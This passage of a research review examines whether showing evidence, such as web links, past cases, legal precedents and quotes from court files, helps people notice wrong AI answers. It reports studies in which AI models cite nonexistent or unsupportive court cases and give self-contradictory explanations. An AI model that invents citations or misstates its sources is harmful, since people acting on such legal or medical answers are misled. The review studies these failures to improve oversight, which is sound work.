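A little over half of the benefit on wrong answers came from the quarter of cases in which someone clicked, assuming clickers and non-clickers would otherwise have done equally well. The rest might come from the visible web addresses or from chance. Clickers may have been more careful to begin with, in which case these figures overstate the effect of clicking. Nearly two-thirds of clickers still gave the wrong answer.

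Participants checked Theta's wrong answers no more often than its right ones. With sources alone, they clicked on 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found no significant difference in its baseline condition. With one display of the model's uncertainty, however, people clicked links more often for wrong answers (20%) than for right ones (12%). Warning users which answers to check may therefore be more useful than giving them another link.

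Kim and colleagues had also watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. They clicked sources far more often, in 64% of the tasks with sources, perhaps because someone was observing them.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Some of Theta's explanations contained inconsistencies that could have alerted readers to a wrong answer. For example, its wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

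Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, so those three questions may have been easier in other ways. None of the right answers had an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment cannot show how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation was inconsistent. Most people accepted the wrong answer even with the contradiction on the screen.

### Related experiments from 2026

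No 2026 study repeats either experiment exactly, but several test related displays. In a study with a human-first design, Chanda and colleagues showed 46 physicians a model's answers to dermatology questions, along with the passages the model cited, and asked whether each passage supported the answer.

| Physician's first answer and model's answer | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
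|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who started with the right answer usually gave it up when they thought the cited passages supported the model's wrong answer. This does not prove that the passages changed their minds, because a physician already persuaded by the answer might judge its evidence more generously, and no group saw the answers without citations. Overall, the physicians' judgments of support were useful, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who rated them found a supportive passage, and on 66% of the others.

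Two other studies suggest that showing people the evidence itself helps. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI answers against a document worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full text, and did about as well. Explanations from a language model also made them fast, but led them to rely too much on the AI. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), people could hover over a figure to see the calculation behind it. Compared with no explanation, this made correct claims seem more accurate in one experiment and incorrect claims seem less accurate in another. Each experiment had 90 participants.

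*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a less favourable result. It tested an interface that links claims in answers about research papers to evidence. The interface lowered participants' trust in the model but did not measurably change how much they relied on it.

### From a cited page to a past case

A web page can directly answer the user's question, while a past case has to be compared with the user's own. If a chatbot tells the woman with the aching jaw to book a routine appointment, a cited health page may say that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack and needs urgent attention. She can see the conflict without any medical knowledge. With the record of the dental patient, she has to work out whether the differences between that patient and herself matter. Past cases may therefore produce a smaller improvement than Kim and colleagues found.

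A past case is usually already on the screen, so users who would never open a link may still read three lines about another patient. They would probably notice if that patient's problem was unrelated to their own. The effect of random citations should therefore carry over best to cases that appear only as a name or a link, as court precedents often do.

The difference between evidence that can contradict the model and evidence that can only support it should apply more generally, since it appeared with both bird photographs and web pages. Users will probably check rarely in other settings too, because comparing two patients takes more effort than hovering over a citation number.

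## Legal question answering with retrieved precedents

Lawyers already argue from past cases, so law is an obvious place to show such cases beside a model's answer. The best-known system combining case-based reasoning with a language model for legal questions is CBR-RAG. Wiratunga, Abeyratne and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether earlier legal questions and answers improve a model's answers to new ones. No user saw the answers or the stored cases, so the study did not measure trust.

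### Earlier questions in the prompt

The store holds 2,084 cases based on Australian legal documents. Each has a question and answer written by GPT-4, a supporting passage from a document, and a list of the names and identifiers in that passage. A stored case is therefore a record about the law, not a precedent, although its passage may discuss one. For example, the question in one record is how *Smith v The State of New South Wales* (2015) clarified what counts as reasonable grounds for searching someone without a warrant. The stored answer is that police need clear, specific facts about criminal activity, not just the person's location or behaviour.

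To find matches for a new question, a program scores the stored cases for similarity. The most successful version combined three comparisons:

score = 0.25 × similarity to the stored question + 0.40 × similarity to the supporting passage + 0.35 × similarity to the names

The program then added the best one or three cases to the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small language model, which wrote the answer.

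Wiratunga and colleagues scored each answer by its cosine similarity to a reference answer, where 1 is the highest possible score. The best setup, which used three complete cases, averaged 0.9141 over 32 test questions, compared with 0.8967 without stored cases. The gain was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because two answers that tell a tenant opposite things, such as "the landlord may keep the deposit" and "the landlord may not keep the deposit", would probably score as very similar.

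The test also favoured retrieval. Mistral-7B wrote the test questions and reference answers from pairs of stored cases, so the store always contained the relevant material. It may not contain the material needed to answer a real tenant's question. Wiratunga and colleagues say the next step is a review by a legal expert.

### Similar cases beside the answer

*ELLA* (Hu, Luo and Feng, 2024) is a chat tool for questions about Chinese marriage law. It displays similar court cases beside the model's answer and highlights the sentences that most resemble the user's question. It also shows which articles of the law resemble each sentence of the answer and lets users choose articles for the model to use in a new answer.

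Three people without legal training tried ELLA on 20 questions about complicated marriages. On average, they found the court cases helpful for 77% of the questions. They said the cases might not match a situation exactly but gave them some idea of the possible outcomes.

Choosing the articles could change the answer. In one example, a man asks whether his girlfriend, who has lived apart from her husband for several years, is automatically divorced. Given three articles, the model wrongly said that she could be, but given only the relevant one, it said that a marriage ends only through registration or a court process. Users reported that choosing articles led to a correct answer in 80% of cases, but Hu and colleagues do not report that a lawyer checked those answers.

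Hu and colleagues conclude that showing the legal basis for an answer increases users' understanding and trust. Their study can't support the claim about trust, because participants did not rate their trust and there was no comparison group without the articles or cases. Participants also worked through other people's questions, so accepting a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

ELLA searches for court cases using only the user's question, so the results can contradict the model's answer, as in open retrieval. This is promising because such contradictions helped some people catch errors in the income and bird experiments. Hu and colleagues did not record how often ELLA's cases contradicted a wrong answer or whether users noticed.

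### Whether the model relied on the precedent shown

ELLA's model writes its answer without seeing the court cases, so users learn nothing about its reasoning from them. CBR-RAG puts the stored cases in the prompt, but the model may still answer from what it learned in training. Wiratunga and colleagues say that knowledge is why the model scored so well without any cases.

*CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that attach up to three precedents to the sentences of an answer. For each suitable sentence, a program picks the most similar retrieved case, even if the model had all the cases in its prompt. The numbered citation can therefore make the case and the sentence look more closely connected than they are, and a reader may well assume that the model took the sentence from that case. For clarity, *CitaLaw* gives lay users only articles of law and provides precedents only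 for legal practitioners' questions.

A simple way to test whether an answer depends on a precedent in the prompt is to remove the precedent and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the precedent. Tracing an answer to cases the model saw only in training is much harder.

Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, attempted this with models that read the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights and predict which human rights the state violated. In principle, researchers could remove one training case, retrain the model and see how its error on a new case changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, this would take far too long, so Valvoda and Cotterell estimated the effect with an influence function:

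influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the training case, z′ is the new case and ℓ is the model's error on a case. The gradient ∇ℓ shows how that error responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the total training error curves around the final parameters. The result estimates how the error on the new case would change if the training case were given slightly more weight. A negative value means the extra weight would reduce that error.

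Valvoda and Cotterell then compared these influence scores with the precedents relevant to each judgment. They called a precedent applied if its outcome matched that of the new case, and distinguished if the outcomes differed. The highest rank correlation between influence and precedent was 0.180, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. They conclude that the models use precedent very differently from judges.

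The 0.180 figure, however, covers every earlier case that involved claims under the same articles and had the same outcome, whether or not the judge cited it. For applied precedents that judges cited, the highest correlation was 0.013. This is weak evidence that the models ignored those precedents, because judges cite so few of the available cases that the correlation would stay below about 0.1 even if a model ranked every cited case first.

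A more useful measure for choosing what to show a user would be how often the judge cited the most influential training case. The evidence on distinguished precedents is also discouraging. The model with the 0.180 correlation had a correlation of −0.026 for distinguished precedents, so cases with a different outcome seem to have contributed little. Lawyers need those cases too, because the other side may rely on them.

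### Whether the judgment supports the answer

A precedent can be useful even if the model did not rely on it, as long as it supports the answer. *AQuAECHR* (Weidinger, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The reference answers came from the court's guides, which cite particular paragraphs of its judgments. The table shows the results for Llama-3-70B, the largest of the four models.

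| Method | Cited statements that the judgments supported | Match with the guides' citations (F1, out of 100) | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then find citations | 4.1% | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Answer first, then find citations and revise the answer | 25.6% | 3.1 | 15.5 |
| Find judgments first, then answer | 68.5% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Keep searching until the judgments seem sufficient, then answer | 70.3% | 7.8 | 4.7 |

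Another model classified each statement as supported or unsupported by the cited paragraphs. The F1 score combines the share of the system's citations that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's citations that the system found.

When the system searched for judgments after writing its answer, it selected paragraphs for their similarity to each statement, but they hardly ever supported it. A tenant would have to read the cited judgment to discover that. Finding the judgments before writing the answer worked far better, although about three in ten cited statements still lacked support.

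The low F1 scores are less worrying because several judgments may state the same rule. A legal expert ranked the answers that another model, Mistral-7B, gave to 20 of the questions. The expert's ranking of citation quality correlated only weakly with exact matches to the guides' citations (0.22), and more strongly with a measure of whether the cited paragraphs had the same content (0.52). All the models are now old, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the scores.

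### Invented and misused citations

AI models sometimes cite cases that do not exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI. Most concern people representing themselves. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the fabrication, so it does not show how often models invent citations.

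Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% with GPT-5.1. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number, so these rates exclude real cases cited for claims they did not support.

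These were general chat models. Legal research tools search a database before they answer, but they still make errors. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (Guan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial tools. Those products may have improved since.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems that answer questions from legislation. On European data-protection law, between 20% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The best system's rate on a national civil code was 8%, but that figure is doubtful because the paper also reports that 17% of its answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted, and the 8% should already include such claims.

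Precedents may be harder for models than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator found errors in 66.9% of the models' references to precedents, compared with 14.8% of their references to laws.

Software can catch some false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in real legal briefs and added false case summaries written by models. A GPT-5 system with access to legal databases found 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. People who receive so many false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings too.

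### Advice from a language model or a lawyer

The clearest evidence on lay people's trust in legal answers comes from experiments that did not vary precedents. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults to read advice on 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Each participant saw nine answers by ChatGPT-4o and nine by lawyers. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, whether they would feel confident acting on each answer.

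| Experiment | Language model | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source stated (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice when they did not know who had written it. When they did know, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and did somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59.

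The preference for the model's advice was modest, and its cause is unclear. The lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words compared with the model's 124. The model's answers were harder to read on a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. Only three lawyers wrote advice, including one who co-wrote the study, so their styles may also have affected the ratings.

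Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was accurate, so the results can't show whether people trusted the model too much. This matters for one pair of answers about a tenant whose contract banned pets but whose landlord had said a dog would be fine. ChatGPT replied that the landlord's spoken consent could change the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer called this a hard argument to make and cited a Supreme Court ruling that upholds contract terms requiring any change to be in writing. A tenant who read only ChatGPT's answer might never check the contract for such a term.

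People's general opinions of legal AI may not reliably predict how they respond to a particular answer. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one member of the public said they "would never rely on it in a legal dispute", while others saw it as a useful aid. Yet in the first experiment by Schneiders and colleagues, people who knew that a language model had written the advice rated it 7.42 out of 9 on average.

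None of these legal studies varied both the presence of precedents and the correctness of the answer, and none used irrelevant precedents as a control, although even the random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues may have raised trust slightly. Guo and colleagues reanalysed law-school questions that came with right and wrong AI answers, but the explanations were not precedents. A related study in a California court examined the use of cited evidence in reviewing debt cases.

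### What lawyers want from a precedent search

Guan and colleagues watched and interviewed five people who work in Chinese law, most of them junior lawyers, to learn how they search for precedents. The participants tried several search terms, skimmed the results and searched again when a case suggested a better term. One explained that some judges write "year-end bonus" and others "annual performance bonus", so a lawyer has to search for both.

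When they opened a judgment, they looked first at the court's opinion and the issues in dispute, and read the facts only if those seemed relevant. ELLA instead highlights sentences that resemble the user's question. A tenant's question mostly describes what happened, so the highlighted sentences would probably do the same. The tenant might then see that another flat had similar marks on the wall but miss why the court ordered the landlord to repay the deposit.

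The participants liked the idea of AI but worried that it would leave out important points or invent material. They wanted help finding and reading the right precedents more than they wanted a persuasive one. The AI would suggest search terms and summarise judgments, and they would do the searching themselves. One participant said she would use a summary at first but probably not rely on it for a specific issue.

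The participants also chose cases to suit their audience. One said that "for different clients, we selectively choose cases tailored to them", and another said that a report for a judge should be simpler. Selective display is therefore not unique to AI. But a client can ask a lawyer which cases support a different answer, while a tool that retrieves only cases with the same answer as its own would never show them to the user.

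Five people are too few to represent the profession, and Guan and colleagues did not measure whether any of these features would help lawyers recognise a wrong answer.

### Authority and disputed answers

In triage, five similar patients provide more evidence than one. Precedents don't add up in the same way, because courts give some decisions much more weight than others. Suppose a search for the tenant's deposit dispute returns three lower-court decisions in favour of landlords and one later supreme-court decision in favour of a tenant. A display that counted outcomes would show 3–1 for the landlord, although the supreme-court decision may settle the question. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes the broader point that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable. It also matters which court decided the case, when and where, and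 whether the decision supports the claim.

The weight of precedent also varies between countries. In common law systems such as those of the UK and US, earlier decisions can bind later courts. China does not treat precedents as a formal source of law, but Guan and colleagues note that its courts must refer to guiding cases issued by the Supreme People's Court. Lower-court judges also have an incentive to follow precedent, because their evaluations depend partly on how often higher courts reverse their decisions.

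A later court may distinguish a precedent, meaning that it finds a difference that justifies another result. Suppose the landlord in the precedent lost because there was no record of the flat's condition when the tenant moved in. If the present tenant signed a detailed inventory, a court could decide the other way. The tenant would have to know that the inventory matters, as the woman with the aching jaw would have to know about the relevance of the dental work.

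For the same reason, a precedent that contradicts the model does not show that the model is wrong, because a court might distinguish it. Contradictions may therefore be a less reliable warning in law than they were with birds, where a photograph either shows the species the AI named or does not.

A court can also overrule a precedent, which means it is no longer good law. The text of the old judgment stays the same, so a similarity search could still rank it first. Its outcome would then be a poor guide even if the facts matched the tenant's exactly. A display of precedents therefore needs to show whether each one is still good law. A record of what happened to a patient has no close equivalent to this legal status.

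Many legal questions have no agreed answer, so it is hard to measure whether users trust accurate answers more than inaccurate ones. If researchers use one lawyer's opinion as the answer key, they will count some defensible answers as wrong. Errors in the key also make users look worse than they are at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and users accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 30 points. If the key is mistaken on a random 20% of questions, the measured rates are:

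answers marked right: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

answers marked wrong: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

Discrimination now appears to be only 18 points. A precedent that really helped users would also seem less helpful than it was.

Researchers could avoid this by asking only questions with settled answers, but those are often the questions people least need a lawyer for. They could instead ask several lawyers to judge each answer and compare users' confidence with the share of lawyers who accept it. If six in ten lawyers accept an answer, a user who is about 60% confident in it is well calibrated. This would be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues relied on a single expert because qualified people were hard to recruit.

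## Court review of debt cases with cited evidence

Legal questions are easier to score when the answer is in the case file, as it often is when a court checks the paperwork behind a debt claim. In the United States, a company that has bought an unpaid debt can sue the debtor. If the debtor does not respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling in its favour without a contested hearing. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff, who spend about four minutes on each case, have to find any faults in the claim themselves.

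In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the company that sued should have been awarded less. The researchers then tested the Default Assistant, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether a claim meets seven requirements and quotes the case file in support. These quotes are evidence about the case under review, unlike precedents, which come from other cases.

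### Finding the quotes before writing the explanation

A case file has about 55 pages on average. The tool converts them into text and then takes four steps for each part of a requirement:

1. A search program retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages.
2. The model copies out the quotes and tables it needs to judge the requirement.
3. A matching program looks for each quote in the file, replaces the model's version with the file's exact wording, and discards anything it cannot find.
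4. The model uses the remaining quotes to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and an explanation that cites them.

In one case, the explanation gave the date of the debtor's last payment as 4 December 2022. Below the explanation, the user could read the sentence in the company's complaint that gave this date and open the page it came from.

The third step prevents users from seeing invented quotes, but it does not ensure that the model chose the right quotes. For example, the complaint might date the last payment to 2022, while a bank statement 40 pages later shows that it was in 2018. If the search misses the statement, the user will see a genuine quote that supports the wrong answer.

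*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced this quote-first method and compared it with a system that cited whole documents as it wrote. With the quote-first method, people took 35 seconds instead of 59 to check a sentence in an answer, and 22 instead of 47 in a summary. Most of the time saved probably came from having less to read, not from the order of the steps. The quote-first citations fully supported 94.4% of sentences in answers, compared with 87.6% for the other system, but 79.9% in summaries, compared with 89.3%.

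People also check answers faster when the model quotes its sources exactly. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), they took over 40% longer to check each sentence when the model paraphrased its quotes. Between 95% and 100% of citations were relevant when the model chose its quotes first, but the share was lower when a program added citations afterwards. Finding the judgments first had a similar advantage on the European human-rights questions.

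### Where students with the assistant did best

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the Default Assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The analysis compares 204 case reviews from each group, or 408 in total. The paper does not explain why this is fewer than the 792 reviews expected from 66 students.

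Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across requirements (p = 0.0001) and took 25.9% less time (about 13 seconds). The table shows accuracy by requirement.

| Requirement | What the file must show | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | Sworn evidence of a last payment less than four years before the claim | 78% | 88% | 87% |
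| Charge-off balance | Sworn evidence of the amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | Sworn evidence of the last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of title | Sworn evidence of who has owned the debt since | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement to debt | A contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | A declaration by someone who knows the records | 97% | 99% | 98% |
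| Request-complaint consistency | A final request for no more than the complaint asked for | 90% | 91% | 93% |

On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant were more accurate than either the students or the assistant alone, but their lead over the assistant was only one to three points and not statistically significant. They saved the most time, about 30% or more, when they would otherwise have had to search many pages for a particular fact.

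The published rates also show which errors the assistant prevented. The counts below are calculated from those rates and may be off by one or two. Each group made 1,428 decisions, seven for each of its 204 reviews.

| | Students alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Met requirements wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

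Nearly nine in ten of the errors the assistant helped students avoid were rejections of sound paperwork. Avoiding these errors helps the company more than the debtor.

Request-complaint consistency was the exception. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 requests that asked for too much, compared with 11 for students alone, but they also rejected about 18 sound requests instead of 13. These changes almost cancelled out, so their accuracy barely rose and stayed below the assistant's. For a debtor who would otherwise owe too much, catching more of the excessive requests was probably the most valuable result in the experiment.

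Recall, the share of defects that reviewers catch, was lower with the assistant on one requirement. Students with the assistant caught 12 of 19 faulty addresses, and students alone caught 13. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, an earlier draft, covered 217 reviews per group and reported a 4.9-point gain in accuracy. In that draft, students with the assistant also caught one fewer charge-off balance defect than students alone, but in the newer version they caught one more. There are so few defects that a single case can reverse the result.

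Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports 53% fewer errors and 33% less time with the tool. In the draft, those were the largest statistically significant improvements on any single requirement. Across all seven requirements, the newer figures imply about 46% fewer errors and 26% less time.

The answer key is another source of uncertainty. Three research assistants judged each case, and the majority view became the correct answer. Before the vote, their agreement ranged from 88% to 100% depending on the requirement, so some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements.

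Court staff might also respond differently from students. Students working alone tended to reject too many requests, while the court had rejected none of 92 randomly chosen requests, six of which had major defects. If staff tend to accept too many, the assistant might help them mainly by catching defects. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), the team is now piloting the tool with the court.

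### When the assistant was wrong

Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but relied on some that students working alone would have avoided. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how well students distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

The assistant alone made about 106 errors. If students caught 54 of these, just over half, they missed the other 52. Since they made 91 errors in total, the remaining 39 must have been right recommendations that they rejected. They would then have accepted 97% of right recommendations and 49% of wrong ones, a discrimination of 48 points. If they caught more than 54, their discrimination was higher. In the prescription experiment, practitioners who saw an example had a discrimination of about 44 points, but deciding whether a drug suits a patient is harder than checking a date.

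It is less clear that the assistant improved this ability. Students working alone also agreed with many of its recommendations, without seeing them. Suppose students with the assistant agreed with d more of the wrong recommendations than students alone did. Because they made 76 fewer errors overall, they must also have agreed with 76 + d more of the right ones. The gap between the two rates widened only if:

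(76 + d) / 1,322 > d / 106

Here 1,322 is the number of correct recommendations. The condition holds if d is six or less. Worledge and colleagues say that over-reliance affected few cases per requirement but appeared across requirements, so d could easily be above or below six. The large gain in accuracy may therefore have come without any improvement in discrimination.

Accepting a wrong recommendation was sometimes reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that researchers should judge reliance by what a person could have expected at the time, rather than by whether the advice turned out to be right. A student who is right 88% of the time and can't settle a question from the file has good reason to defer to a more accurate assistant. That reason doesn't apply if the student could have caught the mistake by reading the quote.

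### Confidence and the missing comparison groups

Students rated their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 points and average confidence by 2.2 points, though the rise in confidence could be due to chance (p = 0.17). The assistant therefore did not make students overconfident on average. They seem to have been rather cautious, since without the assistant they were right 88% of the time but had an average confidence of about 73, calculated from the published figures.

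These averages do not show whether students were less confident in the decisions they got wrong. Students rated their confidence in their own decisions, but nobody asked how much they trusted the assistant.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the quotes, because every student with the assistant saw them together with a recommendation and an explanation. A recommendation alone, from a tool that is right 93% of the time, might have raised accuracy nearly as much. Kim and colleagues separated these parts in an experiment on general questions, where web links reduced over-reliance, but a link takes more work to check than a quote on the screen.

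A group that saw only the quotes would also be useful. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, starts from the hypothesis that evidence helps more without an explanation. If that holds for court files, students might have caught more of the assistant's mistakes by reading the quotes without its explanation.

### A quote from the file or a case from elsewhere

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze, where anyone can quickly check a path that a model has drawn. A quote from a trusted source can likewise let people check the answer to a factual question. They say that showing similar images does not let people verify an answer.

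Chen and colleagues' income and profession experiment is a partial exception to this theory. Similar examples helped people even though no example could prove what a particular person earned, so evidence can be useful without being proof.

A quote from the case file is much easier to check than an analogy to an earlier case. Suppose that in a deposit dispute, the model says the scuff marks were there before the tenant moved in, and quotes the line "scuff marks on living-room wall" from the signed inventory. The tenant only has to find that line and read it. If the model cites a precedent instead, the tenant has to judge whether it applies to this flat and is still good law.

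A quote is better evidence that something is in the file than that something is missing. Fok and Weld make a similar point about mazes, where one blocked path does not prove that there is no way out. If the Default Assistant says that a file contains no sworn evidence of the debtor's address, no quote can confirm this, and the user has to search the file, which is manageable at 55 pages. A tenant who wants to confirm that no court has decided the other way would have to search a whole body of case law.

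The comparison also depends on the question. The seven requirements mostly concern what the documents contain, so a quote can often settle whether they are met. The inventory can show that the marks were there before the tenancy. But if they appeared during it, the file may not show whether they count as ordinary wear, and the tenant may need a precedent to find out. Similarly, a chatbot could quote the message from the woman with the aching jaw to show that she reported jaw pain and nausea, but she would need medical knowledge, or the outcomes of other patients, to learn what those symptoms might mean.
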